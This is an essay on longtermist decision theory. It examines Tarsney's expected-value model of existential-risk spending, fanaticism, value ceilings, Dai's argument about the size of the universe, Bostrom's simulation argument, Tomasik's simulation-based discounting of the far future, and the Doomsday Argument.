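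Tarsney deliberately assumes that the safety spending has a small effect. If everyone alive worked only on safety for a thousand years, he supposes, humanity's chance of surviving that long would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^-14. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Tarsney uses such cautious inputs to test longtermism against the strongest version of the objection.

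After those thousand years, various events could cancel the benefit. Humanity might die out anyway. Or, if it had already died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere, so that the universe would have contained a civilisation in any case. If such events happen at a rate r per year, the chance that the benefit survives for t years is e^(−rt). The expected value is

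p × ∫ (v_E + v_S × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt,

where p is the change in the chance of survival, v_E is the value that Earth produces each year, v_S is the value that each settled star produces each year, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t. If settlers travel outward at a tenth of light speed, the number of stars grows roughly with the cube of time.

The table gives the value of the safety spending relative to public health, which is set at 1. In the third column, humanity stays on Earth. In the fourth, each star supports 300 million people. The last column uses Tarsney's equation with Bostrom's 2003 figure of 10^25 simulated minds around each star. Tarsney describes this case but underestimates each star's value tenfold when converting units.

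| Cancelling events per year | Chance of one in a century | Earth only | People around other stars | Simulated minds around other stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 10^9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10^13 |
| 1 in 7,400 | 1.3% | 0.0001 | 1 | 3 × 10^16 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 33,000 | 10^21 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.01 | 47 million | 2 × 10^24 |

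If people settle other stars, safety spending is better than public health when the yearly rate is below about one in 7,400. If humanity stays on Earth, the rate must be below about one in 83 million, which seems very hard to achieve. But Tarsney shows that this threshold depends heavily on the cautious inputs. If $1 million reduced the risk by one in ten billion and the solar system produced a hundred times as much value as Earth does now, safety spending would be better at any rate below 0.6 percent a year.

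Thorstad also thinks the settlers move too fast. If they spent a thousand years developing each planet before moving five light years to the next, they would advance at only 0.5 percent of light speed. The yearly rate would then have to be below about one in 69,000. This correction is plausible for human colonists, who would have little reason to leave a half-empty planet, but less so for self-copying machines like those Armstrong and Sandberg describe.

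In the last column, safety spending is worth a billion times as much as the public health programme even if most centuries have a cancelling event. Someone who gives that scenario a one-in-a-million chance would still value safety spending at about a thousand times the public health programme. Uncertainty about r has a similar effect. Suppose someone is 99.9 percent sure that the rate is one in 1,000. At that rate, public health is about 3,000 times better in the case with human settlers. If they assign the remaining 0.1 percent to a rate of one in a million, the expected value of safety spending rises to about 47,000 times that of public health.

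Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for anyone who simply maximises expected value. But on some plausible views of the world, nearly all of longtermism's expected value comes from tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

### The problem of fanaticism

Letting tiny probabilities of enormous benefits decide what we do is known as fanaticism. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defines it as the view that for any modest benefit, even if guaranteed, and any probability above zero, however small, there is some finite benefit so large that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the modest one.

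Wilkinson's example involves simulated minds. A donor can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or to speculative research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the very distant future. There is a minute chance that vast numbers of blissful minds would later run on such computers because of the donation. If the number of minds is high enough, the research has the higher expected value.

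Two kinds of small probability are easy to confuse. A single donation may have a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe because it is a tiny part of a large effort, much as a single vote rarely decides an election. If the total risk this century is 10 or 20 percent, it isn't fanatical for humanity as a whole to try to reduce it. The worry about fanaticism is more serious when the payoff depends on something that is very unlikely to be possible, whatever anyone does.

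Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas have shown how hard fanaticism is to avoid. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9 percent chance of working, which looks like an excellent trade. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9 percent of that probability, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has only about a 2 × 10^-22 chance of working, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

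There are three ways to respond:

- Accept every trade, and with it the conclusion that a minute chance of a vast reward can be worth giving up anything. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness.
- Refuse at some point, and so turn down a reward many times larger because of a slight extra risk. They call this timidity.
- Approve of each trade but deny that the last ticket is better than the first. Betterness is then no longer transitive, since each ticket is better than the one before and yet the last is worse than the first.

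*The Lifespan Dilemma*, an online essay, describes a related puzzle in which someone already has an 80 percent chance of living for 10^10,000,000,000 years. Even Bostrom's totals are negligible by comparison, yet a fanatic would give up most of that 80 percent chance for a large enough prize.

### Putting a ceiling on value

The usual way to be timid is to put a limit on how good any outcome can be. Suppose that n happy lives have a value of

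n / (n + 10^12),

which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. Saving a billion lives is then worth about 0.001, and 10^52 lives are worth almost exactly 1. Bostrom's reduction of 10^-20 is worth at most 10^-20, so saving the billion people is enormously better. But reducing existential risk by a full percentage point is worth 0.01 and would still be better than saving them. A ceiling of this kind therefore removes the strangest implications while leaving a strong case for preventing likely catastrophes.

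This formula also leads to strange choices. It gives a quadrillion happy lives a value of 0.999, so someone who could have them for certain should turn down a 99.8 percent chance of 10^30 happy lives, a population a quadrillion times larger.

As with theories of population that have a ceiling, the right choice also depends on beings we can't affect. If nobody else exists, saving a billion people is as good as a one-in-1,000 chance of a vast future. If a quadrillion happy beings already live in distant galaxies, saving a billion people is only as good as a one-in-a-million chance. In Wilkinson's example, a donor choosing between two charities might first have to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived. The donor might even know that every possible discovery would favour the same charity, yet have to prefer the other until the research was done.

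Wilkinson thinks such results are worse than fanaticism, and so accepts fanaticism. The argument shows that the alternatives have serious problems, but not that a fanatic's choices are sensible. Many people will trust their judgment that the malaria donation is better more than they trust any general principle for ranking gambles.

Another proposal, defended in different forms by the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton, is to ignore sufficiently small probabilities. A threshold of one in a trillion would exclude both Bostrom's 10^-20 and the 2 × 10^-14 increase in humanity's chance of survival that Tarsney allows for a $1 million donation. But a million such donations would together raise that chance by 2 × 10^-8, well above the threshold. Under this rule, no individual donor would have a reason to give, even though the donors together would have a good one. The threshold also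 seems arbitrary, because a slight change in a probability just above it could reverse a decision.

Infinity raises a further problem for fanatics. If an action has any chance of producing infinitely many happy lives, its expected value is infinite. But the alternatives, including doing nothing, presumably have some chance of this too. Every option then has infinite expected value, so we can't use expected value to rank them. Fanatics need either a reason to give infinite outcomes zero probability or a way to compare infinite totals, and people who appeal to 10^58 lives rarely offer either.

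### Whether our universe is too small

The same reasoning that makes a billion people look unimportant beside 10^52 could make 10^52 look unimportant beside something larger. In 2014 the computer engineer Wei Dai used this idea to argue that the potential waste in our universe may be too small for a total utilitarian to make it a priority.

Dai imagines a time when physicists thought the universe was equally likely to allow about 10^120 operations or 3^^^3, a tower of more than seven trillion 3s in which each is the exponent of the one below. Tom is a total utilitarian with $1 million, and Eve cares only about herself. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns if the universe turns out to allow only the smaller number of operations, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it turns out to allow the larger.

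Tom should be delighted with the deal, even though it looks bad for him. He thinks money can slightly raise the chance of a good future, and that a good future would be worth vastly more in the large universe than in one of 10^120 operations. He therefore values $100,000 in the large universe more than $1 million in the smaller one. The deal suits Eve too, because she expects to come out well ahead. Physicists now think the amount of computing within our reach is finite, so Tom has to pay.

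Few people are exactly like Tom or Eve, but many are unsure which moral view is right. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, suggest that such a person should imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and do what it would decide. Dai points out that the delegates could bargain as Tom and Eve did. The total utilitarians would trade their votes in small universes for more votes in large ones. Since we seem to live in a small universe, the other delegates, who care much less about astronomical waste, would now be in control.

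The obvious objection is that most of us, unlike Tom, who signed a contract, have never made a deal about the size of the universe. Dai's reasoning requires us to keep agreements that we would have made before we had the evidence, and decision theorists disagree about whether we should. One commenter thought hypothetical deals were unnecessary, because a philanthropist who learns that the universe is small can simply decide that work on the far future is worth less than it seemed and move some money elsewhere. But the deal would change Tom's priorities much more than this would. For a total utilitarian, 10^120 operations are still enough to outweigh any ordinary cause, so lowering his estimate of the far future's value would leave his priorities as they were.

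Dai admitted that the result made the parliamentary model look more doubtful. But forbidding the delegates to trade also has a drawback, because the parliament could then choose an option that every member thinks is worse than another. The argument also works only if value keeps growing with the amount of computing. If value had a ceiling like the one above, Tom would gain almost nothing from the larger universe and would refuse the deal.

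In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai considered a way for a total utilitarian to resist this conclusion. If our decisions could influence a much larger universe, such as one whose inhabitants are simulating ours, the stakes might be far greater than anything our own stars could support. Dai wasn't sure whether this was just another case of tiny probabilities of vast rewards dominating a decision. Dai therefore suggested trying to make civilisation and the AI systems it builds better at philosophy, rather than betting on the idea now, so that someone can eventually work out whether it makes sense.

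## What the numbers imply about our own position

If Bostrom's 10^58 lives come about, the roughly 10^11 people born so far will make up one in 10^47 of everyone who ever lives, and nearly all the others will be simulated. Yet we seem to be living unsimulated lives near the beginning, which some philosophers find too great a coincidence to accept. Possible explanations are that we are simulated too or that the vast future will never happen.

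### The simulation argument

Bostrom developed the first explanation in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, using the same computing estimates as in his work on astronomical waste. He assumed substrate independence and argued that at least one of three things is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level reach technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilisations run simulations of people like their ancestors.
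3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations at our level that reach maturity, f_I the fraction of those that run such simulations, and N the average number of complete histories that each of these simulates. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of human-like observers who are simulated is

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1).

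N could be enormous. Simulating all human thought so far would take at most about 10^37 operations, so a civilisation could run 10^42 such histories with a millionth of the 10^85 operations in Bostrom's later estimate. Even if only one civilisation in 1,000 matured (f_P), and only one in 1,000 of those ran any simulations (f_I), simulated people would outnumber unsimulated people by 10^36 to one. The fraction of people who are simulated can be small only if f_P or f_I is almost zero, which are the first two alternatives.

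Bostrom applies this fraction to our own case through an indifference principle. If a fraction x of people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we have no other information about which group we belong to, we should assign probability x to being simulated. He didn't conclude that we are simulated, because the first or second alternative might be true instead. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites a 2005 paper in which Bostrom put the probability at about 20 percent.

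The argument concerns only simulations of people like us. A civilisation might fill its galaxies with hedonium, or with newly designed minds that know when and where they live, and neither would give us reason to think we are simulated. So we could be unsimulated even if the future is vast, but only if simulations of people like us are extraordinarily rare. If one in 10^47 of the 10^58 lives seemed to the person living it to be an early human life, there would be as many such lives as there have been real people. A civilisation might ban these simulations because they would repeat so much suffering, but the ban would have to hold almost perfectly across billions of galaxies.

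### Whether we should go by the proportions

The philosopher Brian Weatherson challenges the indifference principle in *Are You a Sim?*. Someone who knows that few human-like beings enjoy spaghetti westerns can still be confident of enjoying them, because people know their own tastes. He argues that such proportions should guide us only when we have no better information about ourselves. Bostrom's principle is limited to such cases, so the dispute is over whether our experience of an apparently ordinary world counts as better information.

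Emily Adlam, in *Against Self-Location* (2024), argues that indifference is permitted but not required. Suppose that 1,000 observers have exactly your experiences. If none of them is simulated, you should be certain that you aren't. If one of them is, it seems you should be almost certain, and less certain as the number rises. Adlam replies that the first case is different in kind, because you can be certain without having a view about which of the 1,000 you are. The reply is consistent, but it would let you feel sure that you aren't simulated even if you knew that 999 of the 1,000 were. Many people will find that harder to accept than the indifference principle.

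In *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, Birch accuses Bostrom of doubting some of our evidence while relying on the rest. We estimate what future computers could do from the physics we observe, but if we are simulated, the physics outside may be quite different. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, thinks the best version of the argument avoids this problem. That version claims only that if most observers like us are simulated, we probably are too, so it doesn't start from computing estimates.

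As the Global Priorities Institute points out in a summary, Bostrom's argument can't be stronger than our belief that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people. Thomas (2023) tries to show that we are much more likely to be simulated than not. In Carlsmith's account, Thomas starts by supposing we are unsimulated and argues that we should then expect a very high ratio of simulated to unsimulated people. For example, a 1 percent chance that the ratio is a billion to one makes the expected ratio 10 million to one.

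Carlsmith replies that we needn't accept this starting point. If simulated people were a billion times as common as others, hardly anyone would be unsimulated, so being unsimulated would be strong evidence that simulated people are rare. In the example, this evidence reduces the 1 percent chance to about one in 10^11, and the expected ratio to about 0.01. By the same reasoning, if we are unsimulated, our descendants will probably create few simulated people like us, either because they choose not to or because they never become able to.

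### Tomasik's argument about the far future

The chance that we are simulated also affects how we should compare helping people now with shaping the far future. Tomasik works this out in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016). Suppose there are N simulated copies of you for each original. Most simulations of our century would probably end soon afterwards, because simulating a galactic civilisation takes about as much computing as running one. Only the original can then affect the far future, so your chance of being able to do so is 1/(N + 1).

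Alternatively, you can think of your decision as one that you and your copies make together. If you save someone from malaria, each copy saves someone in its own world, so the decision saves N + 1 people. With a million copies, short-term help becomes about a million times as important relative to work on the far future. Dividing the value of the far future by N + 1 gives the same comparison as multiplying the value of short-term help by N + 1, but doing both would count the effect twice.

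Making the future larger doesn't get around this, because a larger future has room for more simulations of us. Suppose that an average civilisation's future contains K years of human-equivalent experience, compared with E years on Earth in the next century or two. A fraction F of the future's experience takes place in simulations of whole planets at about our stage. Influencing a year of future experience matters T times as much as influencing one now, because future experiences may be more intense and easier to shape, and D is a discount for the difficulty of affecting the far future at all. The value of far-future work relative to short-term help is then

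T × D / (E/K + F).

If F is zero, this grows without limit as K grows, but otherwise it can never exceed T × D / F.

Tomasik sets T at 10,000, in case one ten-thousandth of future experience is 100 million times as intense as ours. He sets D at one in 1,000. He discounts by a factor of ten because it is harder to tell which actions will help, and by another factor of 100 because later generations may undo them. His estimate for F is one in a million. The table uses his T and D, with 10^58 lives of a century each and 10^12 years of human life on Earth in the coming century.

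| Share of future experience in simulations of planets like ours | Value of far-future work relative to short-term help |
|---|---|
| None | 10^49 |
| 10^-15 | 10^16 |
| 10^-6 (Tomasik's estimate) | 10^7 |
| 10^-3 | 10^4 |
| All of it | 10 |

Tomasik therefore still favours the far future, though by a factor of ten million instead of 10^49. With his T and D, helping the far future would be better even if the whole future consisted of simulations of planets like ours. But T is little more than a guess. If future experiences matter no more than present ones, T is 1, and short-term help is better whenever F is above one in 1,000.

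The result also depends on decision theory. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that F is zero and a 1 percent chance that it is one in a million. If you consider only what you can do as one individual, you are almost certainly an original with full influence over the future, and the ratio stays near 10^49. If you count what all your copies do, short-term help is so valuable in the 1 percent case that the ratio falls to about 10^9. Tomasik prefers to count the copies. Someone who counts only their own actions and accepts Bostrom's estimate of a 20 percent chance that we are simulated would lower their estimate of the far future's importance by only about a fifth.

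Tomasik answers several other objections:

- Some simulations might run long enough to have far futures of their own. But a civilisation can't simulate more experience than its computers can support, and it can run many short simulations for the cost of one long one.
- Simulated people might not be conscious. Helping them would then achieve nothing, but most of the lives expected in the far future would disappear too.
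- Identical copies might count only once, which would remove most of the extra value of short-term help. Tomasik rejects this view, and expects that separate simulations would usually differ in small details anyway.
- We might benefit the civilisation that is simulating us by teaching it something. Tomasik thinks one simulation among many would add little, like one answer in a survey of 5,000 people.

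A simulation may also be too small to include the distant people we try to help. The economist Robin Hanson imagines one that contains only a party on the eve of the millennium, created so that a visitor from the future can attend. The guests could not help poor people in Ethiopia, because Ethiopia would not be simulated. Tomasik suggests this may be the first good reason to give slightly more weight to people nearby.

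### The Doomsday Argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie took our early position as evidence that humanity will end fairly soon. Their Doomsday Argument relies on what Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković state it as the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself part of.

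Suppose there are only two possibilities, that 10^12 people will ever live or that 10^58 will, and that they seem equally likely. Your birth rank, or place in the order of all human births, is about 10^11. If you are a random sample, the chance of having exactly this rank is one in 10^12 on the first hypothesis and one in 10^58 on the second. By Bayes's rule, we multiply each prior probability by these chances:

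(0.5 × 10^-12) : (0.5 × 10^-58) = 10^46 : 1.

The probability of the large future falls from 50 percent to 10^-46, and the expected number of people falls from 5 × 10^57 to 2 × 10^12. Each hypothesis now contributes 10^12 people to that expected number, because the large future is less likely than the small one by the same factor that its population is larger.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott made a similar argument about time. If we are observing humanity at a random moment in its history, there is a 95 percent chance that we aren't in the first or last 2.5 percent of it. Olum (2000) reports in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* that Gott took our species to be 200,000 years old and concluded that it will probably last between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years longer. Even the upper figure is less than a hundredth of the billion years that Bostrom allows for people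 on Earth.

### How the self-indication assumption cancels it

Under another principle, the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence that many observers exist. A hypothesis gains probability in proportion to the number of observers it implies. In the example, this multiplies the odds of the large future by 10^58 / 10^12, or 10^46, which cancels the Doomsday Argument and leaves the two hypotheses equally likely.

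Olum defends this with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin, then creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. On the self-sampling assumption alone, you should be 99 percent sure of heads, because you would probably have had a higher number if the coin had landed tails. Olum thinks the answer is 50 percent. If an experimenter had tossed the coin and drawn the occupants from a large pool of volunteers, being chosen would be evidence for tails, and your low room number would be equally strong evidence for heads. He argues that existing is like being chosen. Otherwise you would have to assume that God would have created you however the coin landed, which can't be true of everyone in the 1,000 rooms.

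Olum also describes a strange consequence of accepting the Doomsday Argument. Suppose a nearby star has a 90 percent chance of exploding, and we firmly resolve to settle space if it does, which would multiply the number of people who ever live by 1,000. By the same reasoning as before, the odds of an explosion fall from 9 to 1 in favour to 9 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.9 percent. Making the plan would seem to have protected us, even if the star had already exploded and its light hadn't reached us yet.

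But the self-indication assumption has strange consequences too. Bostrom and Ćirković imagine physicists who are about to test two equally plausible theories, one implying that there are a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely. Even if the test had just a one-in-a-million chance of misleading them and it favoured the other theory, the philosopher would still be almost certain the result was wrong. Bostrom and Ćirković consider this close to a refutation. They also reject the Doomsday Argument, because they think we are free to choose reference classes that don't support it.

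Carlsmith finds reference classes objectionably mysterious and thinks we should consider siding with the presumptuous philosopher. But Carlsmith doesn't think the self-indication assumption restores the ordinary picture of a vast future. The assumption favours worlds with more observers like us, so it plausibly favours the hypothesis that we are simulated. It also suggests that the hardest obstacle to settling space lies ahead. We see no aliens, so some step between dead matter and galactic civilisation must be very difficult, and more civilisations reach our stage if that step comes after it.

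In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) keep the Doomsday Argument without using the self-indication assumption. They take into account that a person with exactly your memories and birth rank exists, and that you are that person out of a total of N people. The likelihood is proportional to 1/N for any N at least as large as your rank. They argue that the choice of reference class doesn't matter as long as the class is large enough for the question. For Bostrom's totals, the class would then have to include simulated minds.

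Brewer and colleagues call the 1/N factor relatively modest compared with strong prior evidence. That is true when comparing a total of 10^12 people with 10^13, where it changes the odds by a factor of 10. But when comparing 10^12 with 10^58, it changes them by a factor of 10^46.

### Newberry's replies

Newberry gives three reasons for not letting the Doomsday Argument undermine his estimates of the future. The first is that the argument is highly contested and that the self-indication assumption would cancel it. This is correct, but people who find the assumption's implication in the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment absurd won't want to rely on it.

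His second reply is that the argument actually implies an infinite expected number of people, given infinite time. In the version he has in mind, the chance that the total exceeds x is about 10^11 / x. Each tenfold range of totals then adds the same amount to the average, so the average is infinite if there is no largest possible total. But it grows very slowly. If the total can't exceed 10^58, the average is about

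10^11 × ln(10^58 / 10^11) ≈ 10^13 people.

This is a tenth of Newberry's estimate for a future confined to Earth and far below the 10^30 he expects overall. The reply therefore fails if physics limits how many people there can be.

Newberry's third reply is that the argument gives only a starting point, which other evidence can change. This is a good reply to Gott, who considers only how long we have lasted. It is weaker against Carter and Leslie, because their update applies to whatever probability the other evidence supports. Someone who was 99.9999 percent confident of the 10^58 lives after studying rockets, astronomy and computers would still have to lower their probability to about 10^-40 after the update.

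### How far the expected total falls

The Doomsday Argument can remove almost all of the expected lives, but only if we are nearly certain that it is sound. Someone who is 99 percent sure of it, and who would give the 10^58 lives an even chance if it were unsound, should still expect 5 × 10^55 lives. This estimate depends on letting a small probability of a vast number of lives dominate the average.

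The simulation argument lowers the number of minds we can expect in our own future, but not the total number that exist. The reduction is roughly proportional to the chance that we are simulated. If that chance is 20 percent and simulated civilisations have no far future, 10^58 expected lives fall to 8 × 10^57. The reduction is enormous only for someone who is almost certain of being simulated, or who counts the good their copies do.

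Simulations of people like us would also weaken the Doomsday Argument. If a millionth of the 10^58 lives felt like early human lives, a random observer would have a one-in-a-million chance of seeming to live early, instead of one in 10^47. A vast future would then fit our evidence much better, but almost everyone who seemed to live at its beginning would be simulated.
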